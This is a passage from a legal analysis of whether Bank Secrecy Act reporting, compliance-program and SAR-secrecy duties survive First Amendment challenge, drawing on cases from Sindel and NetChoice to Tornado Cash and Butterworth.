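Chief Justice John Roberts and two other justices applied exacting scrutiny. Justice Clarence Thomas preferred strict scrutiny, and the other two justices in the majority saw no need to choose because the rule failed both tests. All six agreed that even exacting scrutiny requires narrow tailoring. California collected sensitive information from tens of thousands of charities each year but used it in only a few investigations. It could instead have requested the schedule when it had a reason to investigate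 a particular charity.

That reasoning could be used against the BSA, which also gathers many reports on lawful conduct in order to find a few crimes. But the cases protect freedom of association, a different right from the one in *Sindel*. Koh notes that the Court gave no sign of treating California's filing as compelled speech. The harm was that donors might withdraw their support if officials knew their names. A bank's report of a customer's cash deposit usually reveals no membership or cause, so the 2021 decision does not apply to most BSA reports. The decision would help an organization in the ACLU's position in 1974 if the organization could show that a report revealed its supporters.

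### Reports that call for opinions

Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 are the best support for applying strict scrutiny to reports. Both concerned preliminary injunctions, so neither was a final ruling.

In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a trade association for internet companies challenged a California law meant to protect children online. Before offering a new service that children were likely to use, a company had to prepare a report on any risk of "material detriment to children" from the way it handled data. California argued that the First Amendment did not apply because the reports were confidential and went only to the state. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, concluding that the law made companies give opinions on what might harm children and that it "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State". The panel applied strict scrutiny and found the reporting requirement probably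 invalid.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the owner of the social network X challenged a law on content moderation, which is how platforms decide which posts to remove or restrict. The law required large platforms to report to the state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and the state would publish the reports. A platform could have answered that it did not define a category, but the panel thought that even describing a policy in the state's terms implied a view on how to moderate controversial speech. The panel applied strict scrutiny and found that this part of the law probably violated the First Amendment.

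The panel's conclusion is easier to accept for *NetChoice* than for *X Corp.*, because a company that has to predict harm to children is making its own judgment, while a platform that reports its existing definition of hate speech is describing a policy, which looks more like a fact. The better argument for X is that the state chose the categories and could use the answers to pressure platforms into removing lawful posts. This argument depends on the subject being speech, and there would be less concern if the state chose the categories and asked a food company how it defined "organic".

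### How later decisions narrowed the 2024 rulings

#### Drug prices in Oregon

Oregon's law covered prescription drugs that cost at least $100 a month and had risen in price by at least 10 percent in a year. Manufacturers had to report prices, costs, revenue and profit, along with "the factors that contributed to the price increase". The state published the reports but normally withheld trade secrets. By May 2020, manufacturers had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports.

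A district judge struck down the reporting requirement under intermediate scrutiny. The Ninth Circuit reversed 2–1 in August 2025. Koh read *NetChoice* and *X Corp.* as cases about subjective political or ideological opinions, which Oregon had not demanded. She thought it more accurate to ask first whether a report required such an opinion, and to apply strict scrutiny only if it did. But she did not decide whether *X Corp.* allowed that approach, because she thought Oregon would win either way. She classified the reports as commercial speech about products on the market and upheld the requirement under intermediate scrutiny. She reasoned that Oregon had a substantial interest in helping buyers bargain over prices, and was not just satisfying public curiosity.

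The hardest part of the law to defend was the demand for reasons for a price increase. Koh treated those reasons as historical fact. Oregon helped its case by telling the court it would accept a short answer, such as "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return". An answer this general requires little opinion, but buyers don't learn much from it. Judge Carlos Bea agreed that the state could demand prices, sales revenue and similar facts, but he dissented because he thought that a company's pricing strategy was not commercial speech and that the demand for it failed strict scrutiny.

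Koh's reading fits *NetChoice* better than *X Corp.*, as she partly acknowledged. The *NetChoice* panel asked whether the law compelled companies to give opinions. The *X Corp.* panel asked only whether the reports were commercial speech, the approach the drug companies favored. A later panel could therefore follow *X Corp.* more literally without contradicting anything Koh needed to decide.

The full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case in October 2025. The drug companies then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether intermediate scrutiny is the right test for reports of this kind (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O'Day*). In June, the Court asked for the federal government's opinion (Moreno 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). A ruling could affect other disclosure disputes, including xAI's challenge to a California law on AI training data.

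#### Greenhouse gases in California

On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit distinguished between two California climate reporting laws. One requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The other would require companies with more than $500 million to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several California business groups sued to block both, according to *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026).

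The court allowed California to require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. But, as Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains, it held that the state probably violated the First Amendment by requiring reports on financial risk and on indirect emissions, such as those of a company's suppliers and customers.

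This division is consistent with a line between fact and opinion. A company can calculate its own emissions from its fuel and electricity use, but estimating other firms' emissions takes many more assumptions, and a report on climate risk involves predictions. The ruling also makes it harder to dismiss *NetChoice* and *X Corp.* as cases about regulating speech online, because it concerned disclosures about climate, not about speech. But climate policy is politically contested, so the decision does not show that every business forecast would get the same protection.

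### Comparing the cases

Three features help explain most of these results: whether the report must contain facts or opinions, who receives it, and whether it is about speech or association.

| Case | Fact or opinion | Audience | Subject | Level of scrutiny | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sindel* | Fact | Agency | Cash payments | None; court found no compelled speech | Upheld |
| *Full Value* | Mostly fact | Agency; publication claim premature | Investments | Similar to rational basis | Upheld |
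| *Fidelity* | Fact, with some legal judgment | Agency | Home purchases | None named in the judge's order | Upheld |
| *NAACP* | Fact | State | Association | "Closest scrutiny" | Struck down |
| *Americans for Prosperity* | Fact | Agency, in confidence | Association | Exacting, in the lead opinion | Struck down |
| *NetChoice* | Opinion | State, in confidence | Largely speech | Strict | Probably invalid |
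| *X Corp.* | Policies that imply opinions | State, then public | Speech | Strict | Probably invalid |
| *Stolfi* | Mostly fact, with some explanation | Agency, then public | Drug prices | Intermediate | Upheld |

The audience matters less than *Sindel* might suggest. California lost two of these cases even though the reports were confidential, while Oregon won although it published the reports. Confidentiality still helps the government, because a firm that reports only to an agency is less likely to appear to endorse a public message, but it does not overcome other objections to a report.

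The other two features are harder to separate because both were present in *NetChoice* and *X Corp.* The donor-list cases show that a sensitive subject alone can raise the level of scrutiny, even if the report is purely factual. The climate ruling suggests that requiring opinions or uncertain estimates can also raise it when the subject is not speech, although the law in *Stolfi* survived despite a modest request for reasons. A reporting law is therefore safest when it requires facts about a firm's business and most vulnerable when it requires opinions about what other people say.

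### A cash deposit under both approaches

If a customer deposits $12,000 in cash, the bank has to file a currency transaction report (CTR) that identifies the customer and anyone the customer is acting for.

The case is easy under *Sindel* and *Full Value*, because the bank reports facts to an agency, it got most of them from the customer, and nobody could take the form for a statement of the bank's beliefs. *Sindel* is especially close because it concerned Form 8300, which requires other businesses to report much the same information at the same $10,000 threshold. A court would either find no compelled speech or ask only whether the report reasonably served a legitimate aim. The CTR would pass that test, since cash records can help investigators trace money laundering and tax evasion.

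The outcome is much less certain under the approach the drug companies favored. The law compels the bank to supply specific information, so the court would presume that strict scrutiny applies and ask whether the CTR was commercial speech. That would be hard to show. A CTR describes a commercial transaction but does not propose one or advertise anything, and the bank files it only because the law requires it to. Koh treated Oregon's reports as commercial speech because they gave buyers useful information, but that reasoning would not help much here, since customers never see other people's CTRs.

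If strict scrutiny applied, the government could probably show a compelling interest in fighting organized crime, but it would have trouble showing that mandatory reports are the least restrictive means. Most people who deposit $12,000 have done nothing wrong, and the bank could keep the same information in its files until an investigator obtained a subpoena. The duty to report these deposits, which dates from the 1970s, might then fail, while Oregon's more intrusive demand for reasons survived.

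Koh explained her doubts about this approach with a similar example. Nonprofits must file public tax forms describing their finances and activities, and under this approach the forms would probably face strict scrutiny because they are not commercial speech. Such odd results are a good reason to expect courts to reject the approach, or at least to make an exception for routine financial reports. A court in the Ninth Circuit could do so by following Koh's reading of the 2024 cases, and would probably uphold the CTR.

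The result could change if the customer were an advocacy group depositing cash from a named supporter. The group could rely on *Americans for Prosperity* and argue that the report exposed its donors. A court would have to consider applying exacting scrutiny even if it found no compelled speech by the bank.

SARs are more vulnerable than CTRs to the objection that they compel opinion, because they raise the problem that Arnold left open with the box on Form 8300. Under Koh's approach, the bank's judgment would probably not trigger strict scrutiny, because it is financial, not political, though it might under a broader reading of *NetChoice*. But SARs would also be easier to defend under strict scrutiny than CTRs, because they cover only transactions that give the bank some reason for suspicion.

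## Can the government dictate a firm's internal compliance program?

The government can probably dictate a firm's compliance program, at least if the firm handles other people's money. No court appears to have struck down a BSA program duty on constitutional grounds, though direct challenges are hard to find. One argument for the duty is that it mostly governs how a firm runs its business and affects speech only incidentally. This reasoning is weakest for people who publish financial software but never hold anyone's money. Cryptocurrency advocates argue that a program duty would force these developers to write code they object to.

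### How the duty spread beyond banks

Bank regulators set the first detailed requirements for compliance programs. Congress told them in 1986 to make banks adopt compliance procedures, and they issued rules in January 1987. The rules required each bank to write a program, get its board of directors to approve it and record the approval in the minutes. The program had to include internal controls, independent testing, a named person in charge and staff training.

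Congress added nearly the same four elements to the BSA in 1992. According to FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), that law allowed but did not require Treasury to set minimum standards for programs. Section 352 of the USA PATRIOT Act made programs mandatory in 2001. The provision, now 31 U.S.C. 5318(h), lists policies and controls, a compliance officer, ongoing training and an independent audit (U.S. Code, 2013).

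Little changed for banks at first. In April 2002, Treasury treated firms as compliant if they already met the existing program requirements, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Exemption from mandatory policies and procedures*. Other businesses saw a larger change. Program rules now cover eleven categories of firm, including casinos, insurance companies, credit card operators and dealers in jewels. FinCEN has delayed its rule for investment advisers until January 1, 2028.

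The U.S. Code (2017) also gives Treasury a more general power to require "appropriate procedures" from both financial and nonfinancial businesses. In *Flowers*, the Texas court objected to using this provision to demand reports, but not to the idea that Treasury could make a title company adopt procedures.

### How the elements work together

Suppose a florist deposits $9,600 in cash on Monday, $9,400 on Wednesday and $9,700 on Friday, each time at a different branch. The bank does not have to file a CTR, because the florist never deposits more than $10,000 in a day. But the pattern suggests structuring. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Anti-money laundering program requirements for banks* sets out five elements that should help the bank notice:

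- Internal controls, including written policies, tell staff and software what to look for. The bank's software adds up deposits across branches over several days and flags the florist's account.
- A compliance officer coordinates the work from day to day. The officer's team investigates the alert and decides whether to file a SAR, normally within 30 days.
- Training teaches employees what the warning signs are. A teller who remembers the florist asking how much cash triggers a report knows to tell the compliance team.
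- Customer due diligence means learning what a customer uses the account for, and watching for activity that doesn't fit. The florist had told the bank that most buyers paid by card and that cash sales came to about $2,000 a week, so $28,700 in five days needs an explanation.
- Independent testing checks whether everything else works. A tester, who can be an employee or an outsider, might find that the software examines each branch separately and would have missed the florist altogether.

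The first three elements and the testing come from the statute. FinCEN added customer due diligence by regulation in 2016.

A bank with a sound program can still break its reporting duty, for example if one investigator carelessly closes the alert about the florist. The program itself is defective if the tester warns that the software cannot track activity across branches and nobody fixes it, even if no customer has exploited the gap.

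### What a program failure looks like

TD Bank, then the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money, to file inaccurate CTRs and to fail to maintain an adequate program. It agreed to pay about $3 billion in total, including $1.3 billion to FinCEN. According to the Justice Department, the bank did not automatically monitor 92 percent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, from January 2018 to April 2024. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023. One mostly used large cash deposits and gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards.

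TD had policies, compliance staff, training and auditors, but executives held the compliance budget flat while the bank grew and did not act on repeated warnings from its own auditors. The case shows why regulators look at how a program operates as well as whether its documents exist. It does not help answer the constitutional question, because the bank pleaded guilty and did not contest the duty.

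Penalties for smaller failures are still large. In August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for willful BSA violations, a record for a securities broker-dealer, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

### The attempt to rewrite the rules

FinCEN has been trying to revise the program rules since July 2024. Its first proposal would have required every firm to base its program on a formal assessment of its money-laundering risks, and the board of directors to approve and oversee the program. The proposal drew 86 comments. Many firms already assessed their risks and feared they would have to redo the work in a form that satisfied examiners. Tribal representatives objected that a Tribal Council might have to supervise a casino's compliance program.

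FinCEN replaced that proposal with a new one in April 2026. It still requires risk assessments, but FinCEN separates two obligations:

1. A firm has to establish a program, which means designing policies that suit its risks and arranging for training, testing and a compliance officer in the United States.
2. It then has to maintain the program, which means carrying it out "in all material respects".

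A bank that had designed its program properly would face serious regulatory action only for significant or systemic failures to carry it out. Bank regulators would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before acting. These protections would not cover casinos, jewelers and other non-banks.

In the florist's case, the bank would not face a major penalty for one badly handled alert, but it might for ignoring the tester's warning, because FinCEN treats a failure to respond to test results as a flaw in the program's design. FinCEN also warned that it would not accept "paper programs" that met the rule's terms without helping to detect crime.

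Three bank regulators issued matching proposals in April, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. All were still proposals in late October 2026. FinCEN's final rule would take effect 12 months after it is issued, according to the consultancy K2 Integrity (2026), so firms are unlikely to operate under new rules before late 2027.

FinCEN proposed separate changes to customer due diligence on November 17, 2026. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) explains that banks would no longer have to re-identify a corporate customer's owners each time it opened another account. The proposal also confirms that banks may ask about owners' immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it. WilmerHale warns that a later administration or Congress might scrutinize banks' reasons for asking. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

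### Programs as conduct, and the *O'Brien* test

Most of a compliance program is conduct that expresses no message, such as a bank appointing a compliance officer or running monitoring software. Courts ask only whether the government acted reasonably in regulating such conduct, and the Supreme Court already rejected the banks' due process argument about cost in *Shultz* in 1974.

Some parts do involve words, though. A firm has to write policies, teach its staff and record its view of its own risks. The leading case on conduct rules that burden speech incidentally is *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien had burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction for destroying it. A rule of this kind is valid if it meets four conditions:

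1. The government has the power to make the rule.
2. The rule advances an important or substantial interest.
3. That interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression.
4. The rule restricts speech no more than the interest requires.

A rule meets the last condition if it serves an interest that the government would achieve less effectively without the rule, even if a less restrictive rule is available.

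A bank's duty to maintain a compliance program would probably be constitutional. Congress can regulate banking, fighting money laundering is an important interest, and the government wants banks to notice the florist's deposits regardless of what the florist or the bank believes. Written instructions and training are ordinary ways to make sure a large organization carries out a task.

*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) also helps the government. Congress had threatened to withhold federal money from universities whose law schools did not give military recruiters the same access as other employers. Law schools that sent emails for other recruiters therefore had to send them for the military too. The Supreme Court unanimously treated those emails as incidental to a rule about conduct. A training session on structuring is at least as closely connected to the conduct the BSA regulates as those emails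 were to recruiters' access.

Risk assessments are harder to defend this way, because the firm must put a judgment in writing. They somewhat resemble the reports that the Ninth Circuit found probably unconstitutional in *NetChoice* and in the climate case. But the *NetChoice* reports concerned what children might see online, and the climate-risk reports were for publication. A bank assesses the risk that criminals will misuse its accounts, and it writes the assessment for its own use and for examiners. A court would probably see that as part of running a bank. Still, a firm challenging a program on First Amendment grounds would do better to attack the risk assessment than the duty to train staff.

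### Other reasons for the lack of challenges

Consent to the conditions of federal benefits helps explain why banks have not objected to the program duty, but it explains very little about the duty in general. Banks accept federal charters and deposit insurance, so they may seem to have agreed to the conditions that come with them. The 1974 majority used deposit insurance in a similar way when it rejected the complaint about the cost of keeping records. But a program duty also covers casinos and jewelers, which have neither a federal banking charter nor deposit insurance, and they have not objected either. The Constitution also limits what the government can demand in return for a benefit. For example, the government may not make a firm that receives public money adopt its opinions on unrelated matters.

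Supervision may also make vague rules tolerable. Due process requires a law to give fair notice of what it forbids, and people can easily disagree about what a phrase like "reasonably designed" requires. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed business regulations to be less precise than other laws, partly because a firm can ask the regulator what a rule means. Large banks talk to their examiners constantly, so they often learn of a problem before it leads to a penalty.

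Supervision can also add to the uncertainty. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has complained that it gave examiners "wide latitude" to make judgments that did not always follow the law, and FinCEN cites his remarks to justify its new proposal. Jewelers and check cashers have less contact with examiners than large banks do, so supervision benefits them less. The government's better answer to a vagueness claim is that the largest penalties require a willful violation. TD's auditors had warned it repeatedly, so it could hardly have argued that it did not know what the law required.

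The practical explanation seems more convincing than either of these. Firms have had good reasons to negotiate over program rules instead of suing. Many of those that commented on the 2024 proposal supported basing programs on risk and asked for flexibility and more time. A well-run bank would want some protection against criminals in any case, and Congress described compliance spending as having both public and private benefits. A bank that sued would also be fighting an agency that examines it every year or so and may have to approve its next merger. Because firms have these reasons not to sue, the absence of challenges is weak evidence that a challenge would fail.

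### The argument from software authors

The strongest contrary argument comes from cryptocurrency, where software can let two people pay each other without going through a bank or any other firm. Coin Center, a nonprofit that advocates for open cryptocurrency networks, has argued since 2019 that the government cannot make developers of such software carry out a bank's duties.

Van Valkenburgh (2019), in *Electronic Cash, Decentralized Exchange, and the Constitution*, raised a Fourth Amendment objection to making software authors collect information about their users. He pointed out that bank customers give their information to a bank that needs it for its own business, while authors of published software receive nothing from its users and may not know who they are. If the government made these authors collect the information, he argued, it would be seizing private records without a warrant.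 This objection fits the 1974 decision well, because a software author, unlike a bank, is not a party to the transactions.

The First Amendment argument is more ambitious. Van Valkenburgh and Pieper (2026), in *Software is Speech*, developed it roughly as follows:

1. Publishing software spreads information, as publishing a recipe does, and spreading information is speech.
2. The author of the software does not carry out the payments. Users and the operators of the network choose to run the code on their own computers.
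3. An author who had to identify users or monitor payments could comply only by rewriting the code.
4. The rewritten code would express a view about how payments ought to work, namely through intermediaries that know their customers. Many authors write their software precisely because they reject that view.
5. The law would therefore compel authors to express the government's message, much as Colorado tried to make a designer create websites for same-sex weddings in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023).

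Under this argument, the government can still regulate firms that hold customers' cryptocurrency. It may also regulate developers who keep a digital key that lets them redirect users' funds, because those developers have some control over other people's money.

#### The government's reply

The government argues that it regulates what software does, not the ideas in it. Otherwise, a business could escape financial regulation by automating a service that would need a license if employees provided it. Courts have given this view some support. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code for unlocking DVDs was speech, but it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a ban on distributing the code because the ban targeted what the code could do.

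Judge Katherine Polk Failla relied on *Corley* in the prosecution of Roman Storm, a founder of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments. Prosecutors charged Storm with conspiring to launder money, run an unlicensed money transmitting business and violate sanctions. They alleged that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered more than $1 billion through the service (Fenwick, *Crypto Litigation and Enforcement*, 2024). Storm asked Failla to dismiss the case, arguing that writing the software was protected speech. She refused in September 2024, saying she could not simply accept his account that he was "being prosecuted merely for writing code" (quoted in Blockworks, *Judge denies motion to dismiss case against Tornado Cash founder*). She reasoned that using code to further a laundering scheme was far from the expressive coding that the First Amendment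 protects.

Coin Center's *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's motion to dismiss* argued that *Corley* was no longer good law. The Second Circuit had later struck down a Vermont law on the sale of prescription data without asking whether the information was "functional," and the Supreme Court had affirmed in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). But neither court overruled *Corley*, and a list of prescriptions does not execute anything, so Failla had good reason to keep following it. More recently, in a case about files for 3D-printing guns, the Third Circuit also rejected the idea that all code gets the same protection. It listed five factors to consider, including the code's purpose, how people use it and what, if anything, it communicates.

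Storm's case is only indirect evidence about program duties. Prosecutors cited Tornado Cash's lack of identity checks in the indictment, but they did not charge him with failing to run a compliance program. Before trial, they also dropped the claim that he should have registered with FinCEN. In August 2025, a jury convicted him on the money transmitting charge and could not agree on the other two. The jury therefore did not have to decide whether a software author can be a financial institution under the BSA.

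#### Publishing software and running a service

Coin Center overstates some of its precedents. In *Sorrell*, the Supreme Court saw a "strong argument" that the prescription data was speech, but did not need to decide the point. Coin Center's test for when financial advice becomes a regulated profession comes from a three-justice concurrence in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The test asks whether the adviser takes a client's affairs in hand. The majority relied instead on the wording of the statute.

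The distinction between publishing software and running a service is sound even without those precedents. An exchange that holds customers' cryptocurrency has accounts to monitor and staff to train, so a duty to run a compliance program regulates its conduct just as it regulates a bank's. The exchange may have to write monitoring software, but only as a tool for its own business. Someone who posts code online and then leaves it alone has no customers or transactions, so the duty would regulate only the writing of the code, and *O'Brien* fits such a rule poorly.

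Even under the intermediate scrutiny used in *Corley*, the government would have to explain why it could not get most of what it wanted by regulating exchanges and other firms that hold customers' money. The government would probably win against an exchange but might well lose against an author who only publishes.

A direct test does not look imminent. None of the eleven categories in FinCEN's program rules covers people who only publish software, although Treasury could try to add one. FinCEN has lately moved in the other direction. Pape (2026), in *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*, reported that the agency dropped proposed rules in October 2026 on services that mix users' cryptocurrency to hide its origin and on wallets that people control themselves.

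## Can the government forbid a firm to reveal that it filed a suspicious activity report?

No court appears to have ruled on whether the ban on revealing suspicious activity reports (SARs) violates the First Amendment. Judges have enforced the ban for decades, but mainly in disputes over evidence. The closest free speech cases concern grand jury witnesses and companies that receive secret FBI requests. They suggest that the government can stop a bank from telling a customer about a report while an investigation may still be under way. The ban is harder to defend once the investigation is over, because it never expires and nobody has to decide whether a report still needs protection.

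### When a bank has to file

Under the U.S. Code, Treasury can make financial institutions report suspicious transactions that may point to a breach of the law. Treasury's rule for banks is more specific. As the Justice Department's *Statement of Interest* in a 2005 case explains, it applies to transactions that total at least $5,000 when the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect one of the following:

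- The money comes from illegal activity.
- The customer designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), for example by structuring.
- The transaction makes no apparent business or legal sense for this customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation.

The florist who made three cash deposits of just under $10,000 would probably meet the second condition. The bank does not need proof. It normally has 30 days to file after it detects the activity, or 60 if it has not identified a suspect, according to the FDIC, a federal bank regulator. If a crime is still in progress, the bank must also telephone the authorities immediately.

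### What the secrecy rule covers

In 1992, Congress barred financial institutions and their staff from telling anyone involved in a transaction that they had reported it (31 U.S.C. 5318(g)(2)). According to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Compliance, exemptions, and summons authority*, Congress extended the ban to government officials in 2001, to former employees and contractors in 2011, and, in 2021, to any other information that would reveal the report.

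FinCEN had already gone further in its 2010 final rule, *Confidentiality of Suspicious Activity Reports*, which barred firms from disclosing a SAR, or anything that would reveal one, to anyone outside a short list. It wanted to prevent customers from learning of a report indirectly. For the same reason, a bank may not say that it has *not* filed a SAR. FinCEN imagined a lawsuit in which a bank hands over its files on companies B and C, including its decisions not to report them, but withholds its file on company A. The other side could easily guess that the bank had reported A.

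The rule has three main exceptions:

- A firm may give a SAR to FinCEN, to law enforcement and to the authorities that examine it for BSA compliance.
- It may disclose the underlying facts, transactions and documents, as long as they do not reveal that a SAR exists.
- Banks, securities brokers and some other firms may share SARs within their corporate group for BSA purposes, within limits that FinCEN sets.

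None of these exceptions lets a firm notify a person involved in the transaction. If a private litigant subpoenas a SAR, the firm must refuse and tell FinCEN about the request. FinCEN declined to create a procedure for showing a SAR privately to a judge, even when the filing bank thought this would help its case. Government officials may disclose a SAR when their duties require it, for example to answer a grand jury subpoena or to give a criminal defendant evidence that could clear them, but not to help a journalist or a private litigant.

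#### What the bank may tell the customer

Many banks used to say almost nothing to customers they suspected. In September 2026, FinCEN and four banking agencies tried to change this with their *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026). The agencies explained that a bank may ask where money came from, discuss the dates and amounts of transactions, and tell a customer that it is closing an account because of suspicious activity. A bank may do so even if a well-informed customer could work out that it had probably filed a SAR.

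The florist's bank could therefore ask about the three deposits and say that they looked like structuring, but it could not add that it had reported them. Leaving the bank free to say that much makes the rule easier to defend under the Constitution, because it restricts less speech. It also weakens the government's claim that secrecy keeps suspects unaware, since hearing that the deposits looked like structuring would already warn a guilty florist.

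The joint statement did not change the law or require banks to explain themselves. The law firm Sidley warns in *Permission to Speak (and a Reason To)* that banks can no longer cite SAR secrecy as a reason to tell a customer nothing.

### Immunity and penalties

Congress paired the secrecy rule with immunity from lawsuits. A firm that reports a possible violation is not liable to any person for making the report or for failing to tell its subject about it. The immunity does not block an action by the government. FinCEN also refused to extend it to a bank that investigates a customer and decides not to file.

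Courts disagree about whether a bank must act in good faith to get this immunity. FinCEN's *Federal Court Reaffirms Protections For Financial Institutions Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* notes that most courts have held that it does not. The majority view makes the immunity simpler to apply, because a court cannot easily examine the bank's motives without examining the report. But it may leave a customer with no remedy for a malicious SAR, which the customer will probably never learn about.

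Willfully breaking the secrecy rule is a felony. The BSA's general criminal provision, 31 U.S.C. 5322, sets a maximum of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, with higher limits if the offender was also breaking another federal law. Treasury can also impose civil penalties.

### The report and the facts behind it

People who sue banks often want to know what the bank suspected and when. Courts let them obtain ordinary business records but treat the SAR as privileged, which means that neither side can obtain it or use it as evidence.

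*Whitney National Bank v. Karam* (2004) is the usual starting point. Several people sued a bank for defamation, claiming it had falsely accused them of illegal lending. They knew they could not get a SAR, so they asked for the bank's communications with law enforcement. The Texas court refused, protecting drafts, preparatory discussions and later explanations of a SAR, as well as conversations with officials that never led to a SAR. The bank still had to produce ordinary business records, such as account statements, unless they would confirm that a SAR existed.

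#### The teller's lawsuit

The privilege can create problems for the bank itself. A bank accused Melissa Gregory, a teller in Mooresville, Indiana, of stealing $3,000 from her drawer in 1998. By her account, the bank reported her to the police, who arrested her, and the state dropped the charge the following year. She sued the bank for defamation, negligence and breach of a promise to give her job back.

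In *Gregory v. Bank One, Corp. Inc* (2002), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana, the bank wanted to claim immunity but feared that doing so would reveal whether it had filed a SAR. It asked to submit the defense under seal. A magistrate judge held that even a court could not authorize the disclosure, and returned the confidential papers the bank had already submitted. As a simpler solution, he suggested that the bank assert immunity against any claim that rested on a report to the authorities, without saying whether it had made one.

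This favors the bank. Gregory could still sue over her dismissal and the bank's public statements, which the immunity did not cover. But if her losses came from a report to the authorities, she would have to overcome a defense based on a document she could not see.

#### The Ponzi scheme records

In *In re JPMorgan Chase Bank* (2015), the First Circuit read the disclosure ban more narrowly than the bank wanted. Investors claimed that JPMorgan Chase and a bank it had acquired failed to stop a customer's Ponzi scheme. Their lawyer had obtained bank records from a court-appointed receiver, and Chase tried to keep 55 pages of them out of the case.

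The judges read the pages themselves. Most of the pages listed or described transactions, and none indicated whether the bank had filed a SAR. Chase argued that the pages would expose how it investigated customers. The court replied that the rule protects SARs and information about their existence, not investigative methods in general. Otherwise a bank could hide most of its file on a customer.

The court also doubted that the secrecy rule applied to the investors. The statute and regulations name financial institutions, government bodies and the people who work for them, not outsiders who obtain a SAR. The SAR in question was also already in the public record, and copies were on the internet. The court did not have to settle either point, and it left the investors' First Amendment argument undecided.

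Internal assessments are still difficult to classify. FinCEN wants to protect, "in appropriate circumstances," material that a bank prepares while deciding whether to report. Some courts ask whether the bank wrote a document for ordinary business or to comply with the SAR rules. The First Circuit doubted that anyone could always tell these purposes apart, since a bank investigates fraud for both reasons at once. It instead asked whether a document suggests that a SAR does or does not exist, a test that is easier to apply and fits the wording of the rule better.

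### Journalists and leaked reports

Journalists have not been able to get BSA reports through freedom-of-information requests. *Investigative Journalists Lose FOIA Bid to Obtain GTO Info Reported to FinCEN* (Levy, 2021) describes the Center for Investigative Reporting's attempt to learn who was behind cash purchases of expensive homes. FinCEN found more than 115,000 matching pages but withheld them, and a federal court in California upheld the decision. A separate provision, 31 U.S.C. 5319, exempts BSA reports and records of them from disclosure, so FinCEN did not have to show that releasing the information would cause harm.

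The case concerned reports under geographic targeting orders, but the exemption covers SARs too. In 2002, one court did order the FBI to release part of a SAR. According to the Justice Department, an appeals court put that order on hold and the requester then gave up. These rulings don't resolve the free speech question, because the government's right to withhold its own files is different from a power to forbid firms to talk about the reports they filed.

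The best-known leak came from inside FinCEN. From October 2017 to October 2018, Natalie Mayflower Sours Edwards, a senior adviser there, sent SARs to a reporter, often by texting photographs of them. The SARs concerned the Russian Embassy, 2016 Trump campaign chairman Paul Manafort and others, and were the basis of about 12 articles, according to *Former Senior FinCEN Employee Sentenced To Six Months In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). Edwards pleaded guilty to conspiracy in January 2020 and was sentenced to six months in prison in June 2021.

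Prosecutors said Edwards had passed on about 50,000 documents, including some 2,000 SARs. They also alleged that she had supplied the reports behind the "FinCEN Files", a 2020 investigation by BuzzFeed News and more than 100 other newsrooms into how banks had profited from suspect money. They did not charge her over those reports, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Former Treasury Official Was Sentenced To 6 Months In Prison*. Edwards said she had acted because she saw corruption and official channels had failed her. Judge Gregory Woods accepted that she might have started as a whistleblower, but thought she had let a journalist cultivate her as a source.

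The case shows that the government enforces the secrecy rule against its own staff. It is a poor guide to a bank's rights because Edwards pleaded guilty and because the government has more power over what its employees do with confidential files than over what a private firm says about its own conduct.

### The closest First Amendment cases

*Shultz* (1974) does not help the government here, because the majority noted that banks were free to notify customers about the reports at issue. Three later groups of cases are more relevant.

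#### Grand jury witnesses

In *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), the Supreme Court struck down part of a Florida law that permanently barred grand jury witnesses from revealing their testimony. Michael Smith, a newspaper reporter, had written about alleged wrongdoing by local officials and then had to testify about it. After the grand jury finished its work, he wanted to publish an account of the investigation, including his own testimony.

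Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who had written the *Shultz* opinion sixteen years earlier, ruled for Smith in an opinion for a unanimous Court. He reasoned that most of the usual arguments for secrecy weaken once an investigation ends, because there is no longer a suspect who might flee. A witness who fears retaliation can stay silent. The state's wish to protect the reputations of people the grand jury had cleared could not by itself justify punishing truthful speech.

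Justice Antonin Scalia added that a ban on revealing what a witness learned inside the grand jury room would raise a different question, which the Court did not decide.

#### FBI letters

A national security letter is an FBI demand for customer records from a phone company, internet provider or bank. The FBI can issue one without a judge's approval and can forbid the recipient to mention it. The Second Circuit first considered these gag orders in 2006 and sent the dispute back to the lower courts. Hibbitts (2006), in *National Security Letter speech ban ruling [2nd Circuit]*, reported that the decision suggested a permanent ban might violate the First Amendment. One judge made that suggestion in a separate opinion, so it was not binding.

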